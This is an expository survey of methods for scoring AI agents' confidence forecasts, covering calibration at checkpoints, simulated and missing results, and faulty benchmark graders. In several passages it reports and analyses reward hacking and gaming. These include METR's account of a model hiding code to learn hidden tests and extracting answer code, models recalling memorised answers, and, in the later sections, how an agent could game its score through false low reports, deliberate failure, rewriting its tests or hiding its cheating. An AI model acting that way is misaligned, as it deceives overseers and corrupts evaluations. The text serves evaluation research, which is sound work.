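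Another approach is to ask for the joint probability directly. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) prompts the model after each step of a derivation for its confidence in that step and its confidence that every step so far is correct. An evaluator who finds the first invalid step can then label every joint figure, as 1 before that step and 0 from there on. The joint figure should never exceed the figure for the step alone, which can be checked without labels. The method covers reasoning without tools, where an invalid step stays invalid. For an agent that can recover from errors, the probability that every step so far is correct still differs from the probability of success.

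### Scoring the forecast at checkpoints

Lin and colleagues score forecasts of whether a run will ultimately succeed, made at several points during the run, which they call checkpoints. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, is the usual expected calibration error computed over several forecasts per run.

They computed it on four models in three experiments. In the first, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different articles. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search for an article or give its answer. After each step it stated its confidence in that action and in the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro later answered the same questions. The second experiment used the chains of four questions. In the third, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played 134 ALFWorld games with a limit of 50 steps,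 for 512 and 416 runs respectively.

The researchers compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. In the table, a gap is the average forecast minus the observed success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps | Brier score of stated forecast | Brier score of step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
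| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 | About 0.05 above the baseline | n/a |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's figure for late steps comes from only 13 checkpoints. This is probably because successful runs tend to finish early. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps and a 97 per cent success rate on the easiest type of ALFWorld task, compared with 46 steps and 13.5 per cent on the hardest. An agent still working at step 45 will therefore probably fail, and if it keeps repeating its first forecast, it will be far too optimistic by then.

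Pooling the checkpoints can hide this pattern. Suppose an agent forecasts 0.6 at 100 early checkpoints, where 75 per cent of runs succeed, and at 100 late ones, where 45 per cent do. The overall success rate is 60 per cent, so the pooled error is zero, although the forecasts are 15 percentage points too low early and 15 too high late. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues adjusted the forecasts with a single correction for all checkpoints, which cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. They recommend reporting the signed gap between forecast and success rate for each stage.

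In ALFWorld, the step number was a better predictor than either model's stated forecasts by calibration, Brier score and AUROC. Llama's AUROC was 0.293, so its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. Recalibration reduced its calibration error to less than 0.001, but only by making the forecast nearly constant. The resulting Brier score of 0.098 is what a constant forecast at the base rate of 0.11 would get.

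The results on HotpotQA were less clear. Qwen's stated forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but gave slightly worse probabilities, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini's forecast ranked runs clearly better but gave clearly worse probabilities. The runs were short, so the step number provided little information.

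The agent makes these forecasts during the task, but they concern the task as a whole. Its separate confidence in each action concerns a single step, and in ALFWorld the researchers could test it against the planner's labels. For both models, confidence in actions was too low at every step, while the forecasts for the task became much too high. The accuracy of one figure is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of the other. Confidence in actions may have been too low partly because the labels counted a step as correct if it left the agent no worse off. If the agent took the question to mean "Will this action help?", it was applying a stricter standard.

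### Predicting success from the whole record

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) compute 48 features from the token probabilities of a finished run, rather than asking the agent how confident it is. The features cover changes in confidence from step to step, its instability within a step, the first and last steps, and the length of the run. A logistic regression, which weights the features and converts their total to a probability, then predicts whether the task succeeded.

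They tested the method on eight benchmarks, ranging from factual questions to GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. A language model judged the results, and its judgments matched those of human experts on 90 to 95 per cent of a checked sample. The table covers the three benchmarks they highlight and compares stated confidence with the version of the method that keeps only the most useful features.

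| Benchmark | Calibration error: stated | Calibration error: new method | Brier: stated | Brier: new method | AUROC: stated | AUROC: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.140 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.523 | 0.213 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.531 | 0.090 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Most of the improvement on HLE, where it looks greatest, may come from learning that the agent nearly always fails. Another baseline, the token probability of the last step, had a calibration error of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561 on HLE. Subtracting the square of the calibration error, 0.471, from the Brier score leaves 0.090 for the variation in results. If that baseline's forecasts hardly varied, this implies a success rate of about 10 per cent. A constant forecast of 0.1 would then have a Brier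 score of 0.090, the same as the new method. The small rise in AUROC, from 0.614 to 0.644, also supports this reading. The results on SimpleQA are better evidence that the features separate good runs from bad ones.

The length of a run may explain some of this success. When Lin and colleagues gave their HotpotQA baseline the final number of steps, which is unknown during the run, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. Zhang and colleagues include the number of steps among their features, which is legitimate for forecasts made after a run ends, but their main comparisons lack a baseline that uses length alone.

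Zhang and colleagues' method tests confidence in the whole task, although its inputs describe the parts. If unusual uncertainty in the first step predicts failure, that step may have been wrong, or the task may have been hard from the start. None of the features has its own label. The method also can't warn anyone in time to intervene, because it uses the last step. They suggest applying the same features to unfinished runs, and the checkpoint measure could then score the resulting forecasts.

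### Training the agent on the score

Hathidara used a scoring rule to train an agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to state better forecasts. At each step, the agent stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. In the live ALFWorld experiment, it made six attempts at each task. The reward for each step's forecast was 1 − (c − Y)², or one minus its Brier score, where Y was the outcome of that attempt. The training favoured steps with rewards above the average for the six attempts, and also rewarded success at the task.

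Training the policy and the forecast together raises the danger that an agent will fail on purpose because failure is easy to predict. Here the weights prevent it. If p is the chance of success and the forecast is honest, the expected reward for success and forecast together is

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²,

which rises with p, so deliberate failure never pays. This follows from giving the forecast the same weight as success. With a larger weight, an agent that had only a small chance of succeeding would do better to fail for certain. In the experiment, success rates stayed at 19 to 20 per cent, as before training.

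The reward was not a strictly proper scoring rule, though. Hathidara added terms to keep confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1, and none of the live ALFWorld versions used the Brier reward alone. In one version the extra term was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero shows that an agent that believes its probability of success is p does best to report (p + 0.2)/1.4. Only 5.7 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts (failed ones last much longer), and an agent with a belief of 0.057 does best to report 0.18. This version's remaining calibration error of 0.115 may come partly from the added term.

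| Measure, live ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four versions | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 | 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.5 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% | 20% |

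Most of the fall in the Brier score comes from the agent learning how rare success is, as Hathidara acknowledges. The last two rows give better evidence that the agent also learned to tell cases apart.

In the first environment, training helped the confidence scores distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but it did not clearly help them distinguish good attempts from bad. Hathidara tested the second ability by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On those comparisons, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, with no significant gain. The test was weak because only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both kinds of attempt. Across all tasks, the AUROC at the first step, before any feedback, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. In a second environment, the text adventure TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC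 over the first three steps by 0.070.

As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a baseline that uses only the step number was hard to beat. It ranked at least as well as every trained version when all steps were included, but its AUROC over the first three steps was 0.5, which is chance level, so Hathidara concentrates on those steps.

A separate experiment compared reward rules on recorded runs from WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training with the Brier score gave an AUROC of 0.864, the logarithmic score 0.828 and the absolute error 0.839, with overlapping margins of error. Training without a calibration reward gave 0.559. Hathidara concludes that having a calibration reward matters more than its form. This holds for ranking, but AUROC can't show the absolute error's bias towards extreme reports. Showing whether an improper rule does harm here would require comparing Brier scores or calibration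 errors.

### Separate confidence in retrieval, tools and verifiers

Researchers usually ask an agent that searches for evidence to state its confidence only after it has answered. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) also asked agents for their confidence after each retrieval of Wikipedia passages. Across four models, the confidence stated after the last retrieval had a lower calibration error than the confidence stated after the answer. By altering the network's internal activity at different points, the researchers also found that the earlier figure strongly influenced the later one. An agent's confidence in its answer may therefore come largely from its confidence in the evidence.

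However, they scored both figures against whether the answer was correct, so neither score tests retrieval. An agent might find nothing useful and still answer correctly from memory, or find the right passage and misread it. Testing retrieval would require a label for whether the passages contained the information needed to answer the question.

Their training method gives a reward of c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, where c is the agent's stated confidence. This is the absolute error with its sign reversed, plus a bonus for right answers that does not depend on c, so it has the same bias towards extreme reports. The method limits the effect by treating confidence above 0.9 as 0.9 and below 0.1 as 0.1. On one model it reduced the average Brier score over eight question sets from 0.497 to 0.220, beating the 0.258 of a rival trained with the Brier score. Perhaps it did well because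 training ended before the reports reached the extremes. Even so, a constant forecast equal to the agent's accuracy on each set would have scored slightly better, averaging about 0.21.

Tool calls have a similar labelling problem. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a valid and relevant shell command that fails because a file is missing. If the label records whether the action advanced the task, this command is marked as a failure, even though the agent's choice was reasonable. An evaluator could use two labels, one for whether the command was a sensible choice given what the agent knew, and one for whether it returned the expected result. The first is closer to the solver indicator and the second to the model indicator.

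The critic in their method acts as a verifier, which checks the agent's work. A simulation on Mind2Web tested whether the critic directs attention to the right steps. In each task, a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence, which raised the success rate from 2.1 to 23.7 per cent. Choosing the steps by confidence stated after explicit reasoning raised it to 22.6 per cent, and an ideal choice raised it to 34.9 per cent. The simulation ignores any effect of a correction on later steps.

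A verifier's verdict can also be uncertain. After each run, the labelling model in Zeng and colleagues' method votes five times on whether a step helped, and the software keeps only the majority verdict. The share of votes could serve as the verifier's confidence, which an evaluator could score against human labels using the Brier score.

The evaluator could label all these parts more directly by adapting the substitution test for solvers. The agent would forecast whether a specified change at one step, such as a better search result or a corrected command, would raise its chance of success by a stated amount. The evaluator would then copy the environment at that step and run the agent from there many times, with and without the change. Lin and colleagues similarly define the value of an intervention as the difference in expected results between intervening and carrying on. This is feasible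 in a simulated household or a copy of the order database, but not on live accounts, where each run would issue a real refund.

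## What happens when the ground truth is simulated, missing or wrong?

A copy of the order database lets an evaluator test the refund agent many times without paying anyone, but the results then come from the copy. A scoring rule can't correct for this, because it compares each forecast with the recorded label, whatever produced that label. If the record shows a success with probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

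(f − q)² + q(1 − q),

so the best report is q. An agent whose true chance of success is p, and which honestly reports p, has an expected score (p − q)² worse than that. An engineer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores best will end up with one that forecasts the record.

### Simulated results

Suppose the truck's software forecasts a 0.8 chance of arriving on time. In its simulator, 80 per cent of runs arrive on time, but only half of real deliveries do. On simulated runs, the forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the best any constant forecast could achieve there. On real deliveries, its expected score is 0.3² + 0.25 = 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. More simulated runs would not expose the error, because they would only estimate the 0.16 more precisely.

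The agent can't find the error by examining itself either. Lin and colleagues point out that some of a language-model agent's uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, which introspection can't measure. Israelsen and colleagues concede that their own framework has a similar limit, since an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

Simulated runs are the right ground truth for the solver indicator because it is about how good a plan is given the agent's model, and the trusted solver plans with that same model. For the outcome indicator, simulated runs are only a substitute for real ones.

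A simulator built by somebody else provides a partial check. If the truck succeeds 60 per cent of the time there, the forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.28, and the evaluator knows that at least one simulator is wrong. Acharya and colleagues similarly scored forecasts from a learned world model in the original simulated environment. That could reveal where the learned model differed from the simulator, but not whether the simulator matched real robots. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams may have taken the gang's habits from the same police report.

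An evaluator with only one simulator can change the simulator's assumptions. Suppose the truck arrives on time in 80 per cent of runs when the gang gives chase, but in 30 per cent when it waits in ambush. The expected score of the same forecast is 0.16 if the gang gives chase and 0.46 if it waits. With a difference that large, somebody should find out what the gang really does, because the simulator can't settle it.

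Even a few real runs can expose an error as large as the one in the example. The evaluator could make 20 real deliveries and reject the forecast of 0.8 if 12 or fewer arrive on time. This test would reject the forecast only 3 per cent of the time if it were right, and 87 per cent of the time if the true rate were 0.5. If the true rate were 0.7, the test would reject the forecast only 23 per cent of the time, so passing it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

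Simulated runs can make a small real sample go further. The evaluator simulates each real delivery from the same starting positions, measures the average difference between the real and simulated results, and uses it to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. How much this helps depends on how good the simulator already is:

| | Good simulator | Poor simulator |
|---|---|---|
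| Simulated success rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Real success rate | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Real runs needed, compared with using real runs alone | About a quarter | About five sixths |

The table assumes that every delivery that succeeds in reality also succeeds in simulation, and that simulated runs cost almost nothing. With the poor simulator, the correction is nearly as uncertain as the real success rate, so the evaluator saves very little.

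### Cancelled tasks

Normal operation also provides real results, but only for tasks that somebody approved. A dispatcher who cancels every delivery with a low forecast never learns how many would have arrived, so the results can't show whether the agent's low forecasts were far too pessimistic. Such pessimism matters because, according to Conlon and colleagues, giving a capable robot too little autonomy may create unnecessary work for the supervisor, who has to spend more time controlling it.

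Suppose the truck's software forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for each of 100 deliveries and 0.2 for each of another 200. The first forecast is right, but the true success rate for the 200 is 0.5. If the dispatcher approves only the 100, the software's expected Brier score is 0.16 and its calibration looks perfect. Its expected score over all 300 would have been 0.28. The evaluator can't work that out from the record, because without the 200 missing results the overall score could be anywhere from about 0.08 (if all of them would have failed) to 0.48 (if all would have succeeded).

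The remedy is to approve some of the low-confidence deliveries at random. If the dispatcher approves 10 per cent of the 200, each of those 20 results gets a weight of ten because it represents ten deliveries. Combining the 20 results with the other 100 without weights would give an expected score of 0.19, because the low-confidence group would count for far too little. With the weights, the expected score is the correct 0.28.

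Even with weighting, the estimated success rate for the 200 deliveries rests on only 20 results, so at a true rate of 0.5 its standard error is √(0.25/20), or about 0.11. Twenty results are enough to reveal severe pessimism, but not to tell a rate of 0.5 from one of 0.4. If the true rate is 0.5, there is an 87 per cent chance of eight or more successes, which would be strong evidence against a forecast of 0.2.

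The dispatcher should draw exactly 20 deliveries. If software instead approves each delivery independently with a 10 per cent chance, the number approved will vary, and dividing the weighted successes by 200 raises the standard error to about 0.15. Dividing by the total weight of the approved deliveries avoids most of that increase.

The choice also has to be random. A dispatcher usually overrules the agent for a reason, perhaps because the map shows an easy route. If 18 of 20 such deliveries arrive, that is weak evidence about the other 180.

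If the forecast of 0.2 is right, about 16 of the 20 randomly approved trucks will fail, which may be acceptable for doughnuts but not for medicine. The dispatcher can approve fewer of the riskiest deliveries, as long as the evaluator weights each result by one divided by its chance of approval. But a delivery with a 2 per cent chance of approval would have a weight of 50, so a single result could dominate the estimate. If some deliveries are too dangerous ever to approve, the evaluator can only simulate them and accept the weaknesses of simulated results.

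Results can also go missing when a person intervenes during a task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), online participants supervised a robot through navigation tasks and could change its level of autonomy or control it themselves. If a person takes over halfway and the robot arrives safely, the result doesn't show what the robot would have done alone. Counting every takeover as a failure would make the same robot look worse under a cautious supervisor than under a relaxed one. An evaluator can let some randomly chosen runs continue without help where that is safe, or ask the agent to forecast success with a supervisor present.

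### What the 255 supervisors showed

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 online participants made this same choice between approving and cancelling. Each participant saw randomly generated road maps with different goals and different starting points for the truck and the gang. Some saw the outcome indicator translated into words, some saw the solver indicator and some saw both. A control group saw neither. All groups had the same agent. The group with both reports completed the most deliveries, which is evidence that the reports were useful but not that they were accurate.

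Suppose half of all runs have a 0.9 chance of success and half have a 0.3 chance, but the agent reports 0.5 and 0.1. Both reports are much too low, and their expected Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 from always forecasting 0.6, the overall success rate. Yet a supervisor who has learned that 0.5 is a good sign can use the agent's reports to pick out every easy run, which is impossible with the constant forecast. The number of completed deliveries can also rise simply because people approve more runs. Testing accuracy would have required comparing the reports with the results of all the runs, including the cancelled ones. Researchers can do this in a simulated experiment by running the cancelled deliveries too.

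Participants who saw both reports also trusted the agent slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues take the small average increase as a sign that people's expectations reasonably matched what the truck could do on a difficult task. The small increase could also mean that many participants paid little attention to the reports.

Confidence reports don't always help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had participants choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission, with advice from an automated system. More transparency about the advice helped people judge when to accept it, but information about the system's confidence did not. These participants were deciding whether to agree with a recommendation, whereas the delivery supervisors were deciding whether to let an agent act at all, so a benefit in one setting is weak evidence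 of a benefit in the other.

### Graders that make mistakes

Some records are complete but wrong. Suppose a programming agent fixes 90 per cent of the bugs it works on, and the automated tests reject 30 per cent of its correct fixes but never pass a bad one. The recorded success rate is then 63 per cent (0.9 × 0.7).

| Forecast | Expected Brier score, recorded labels | Expected Brier score, correct labels |
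|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.306 | 0.090 |
| 0.63 | 0.233 | 0.163 |

The faulty tests reverse the ranking. Engineers who trained the agent on these labels would teach it to underrate its work.

OpenAI found faults like this in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent).

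In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. In one task, a function had to have a particular name, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the agent had no reason to do. One description covered a single bug, while the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

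The 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. An agent that solved every problem correctly, but failed the tests on those 82, would have a recorded success rate of 83.6 per cent. If it forecast certain success each time, its Brier score would be 0.164. A constant forecast of 0.836 would score better, at 0.137. The 362 tasks that the engineers did not review may include more faulty ones.

Some models pass faulty tests because they were trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A confident forecast on such a task may match the label, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new project.

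OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

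This 30 per cent is the share of tasks that are broken, not the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and models pass some of the broken tasks. The best recorded success rate is 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count of 249, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. This was the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agent review's for 4.1 per cent. There is also some evidence of copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record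 past changes to the code.

Labelling errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average success rate and still distort the scores. Suppose an agent solves 75 per cent of tasks, and the tests reject 10 per cent of its correct solutions and pass 30 per cent of its incorrect ones. The recorded success rate is also 75 per cent, but 15 per cent of the labels are wrong. An agent that knew exactly which of its solutions were correct would have a Brier score of 0.15 instead of zero.

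### Correcting for the grader

If the evaluator knows the error rates, the simplest correction is to convert each forecast before scoring it. Let a be the share of correct solutions that the tests reject and b the share of bad ones that they pass. A forecast f that the solution is correct implies a forecast of

f(1 − a) + (1 − f)b

that it will pass. In the example with a true rate of 0.9, a is 0.3 and b is zero, so the forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.63 and gets 0.233, the best expected score available on those labels. Honest reports are again the best ones, provided that a and b add up to less than one.

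This works only if the error rates are the same for every task, or at least unrelated to the forecasts. The SWE-bench tasks don't meet this condition, because a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention rejects nearly every solution, while the test for the next task may be fine. The rates also vary between models, since some have memorized the answers.

Checking a random sample of labels by hand avoids these assumptions. Suppose the tests pass 630 of the bug-fixing agent's 1,000 attempts and reject 370, of which 270 were in fact correct. Engineers who examine 50 of the rejected fixes, chosen at random, should find that about 73 per cent were correct. The estimated true success rate is then (630 + 0.73 × 370)/1,000, or 0.90, with a standard error of about 0.023. Giving each of the 50 corrected labels a weight of 7.4 (370/50) produces an expected Brier score of 0.09 for the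 honest forecast, which is the correct value.

The engineers also need to examine some of the fixes that passed. If they check 50 and find no mistakes, up to about 6 per cent of the passes could still be wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to catch tests that are too strict but also likely to miss ones that are too lenient. If an evaluator deleted the faulty tasks found by such an audit, they would remove mostly failures and leave the undeserved passes in place.

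### Does cheating count as success?

Experts can agree on everything that happened in a run and still disagree about its label. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, encountered this while estimating the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

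| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although they all come from the same model's attempts at the same tasks.

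The score for an agent's confidence also depends on whether cheating counts as success. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.8 chance of success on each of 100 tasks. It solves 50 by permitted means, passes the tests on 30 by cheating, and fails 20. Its Brier score is 0.16 if cheating counts as success and 0.34 if it counts as failure. The forecast exactly matched the share of tasks that passed the tests, but was 0.3 higher than the share solved by permitted means.

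Discarding the 30 tasks gives a score of 0.21 but leaves results missing. An agent may cheat more often on tasks it can't otherwise solve, which would make the remaining tasks easier than the full set. When METR discarded cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

The evaluator should therefore define success before asking for forecasts. Better still, the evaluator can ask for the probabilities of three results (solved by permitted means, passed by cheating, and failed) and grade them with the multi-class Brier score. The instructions also have to stay the same, because METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the evaluator detects cheating. An evaluator who misses 10 of the 30 cheating attempts will record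 60 proper solutions instead of 50.

### Agents that gain from a good score

Unlike in the cases so far, the agent has a reason to interfere with its own labels if engineers train it on its forecasting score, or if they choose between agents by that score and let those agents pick their own tasks.

The easiest way to improve a Brier score is to choose predictable tasks. An honest forecast has an expected score of about 0.02 on a task with a 0.98 or 0.02 chance of success, compared with 0.25 on a task with even odds. Comparing the agent with a constant forecast doesn't solve this problem. An agent that chose equal numbers of near-certain successes and near-certain failures would score 92 per cent lower than the constant forecast without judging any difficult cases. The evaluator should assign the tasks and give competing agents the same ones.

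An agent can also use its reports to avoid being scored. Suppose half of the deliveries have a 0.95 chance of success and half have a 0.6 chance, and the dispatcher approves any with a forecast above 0.5. An honest agent's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.144. If the agent reports 0.1 for the harder half, the dispatcher cancels those deliveries and the agent's average falls to 0.048. The Brier score is no longer proper, because the report affects whether the evaluator sees the result. Approving some low-confidence deliveries at random removes this advantage. If the dispatcher approves a tenth of them and the evaluator weights those by ten, the false reports raise the average score to 0.269.

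The most direct way for an agent to raise its score is to change the result. It can deliberately fail after forecasting failure, as the truck could by stopping short of its goal. If it can rewrite its own tests, it can forecast certain success and get a perfect score every time. The agent therefore must not be able to tamper with the grader, and people should inspect a random sample of the runs that passed.

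These inspections could become less informative if engineers also trained the agent on what they found, because it might learn to hide its cheating. Similarly, METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they could have learned to evade detection. It found Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR also considers it a good sign that OpenAI chose not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

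The metrics in DARPA's competency programme were for agents that did not use their competency reports to improve their performance. Israelsen and colleagues made the same choice, which they describe as a way to limit the work to the foundations of reports that people can understand and act on. Separating reporting from self-improvement fits the programme's purpose. DARPA's programme page, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning*, emphasises better teamwork between people and machines, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *CAML* (2023) adds that users must be able to trust their machine counterparts. An agent that uses assessments only to improve itself does not need figures that a person could rely on, and it may be enough for the assessments to favour the better option.

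The separation also makes the reports easier to score. Suppose a truck forecasts a 0.4 chance of success on its planned route, switches to a safer route because of that forecast, and then succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The original forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but its expected score is 0.32, worse than the 0.24 it would have had if the truck had kept to the plan. The evaluator should score a new forecast made after the switch. Testing the original forecast would require keeping some randomly chosen trucks on the planned route.
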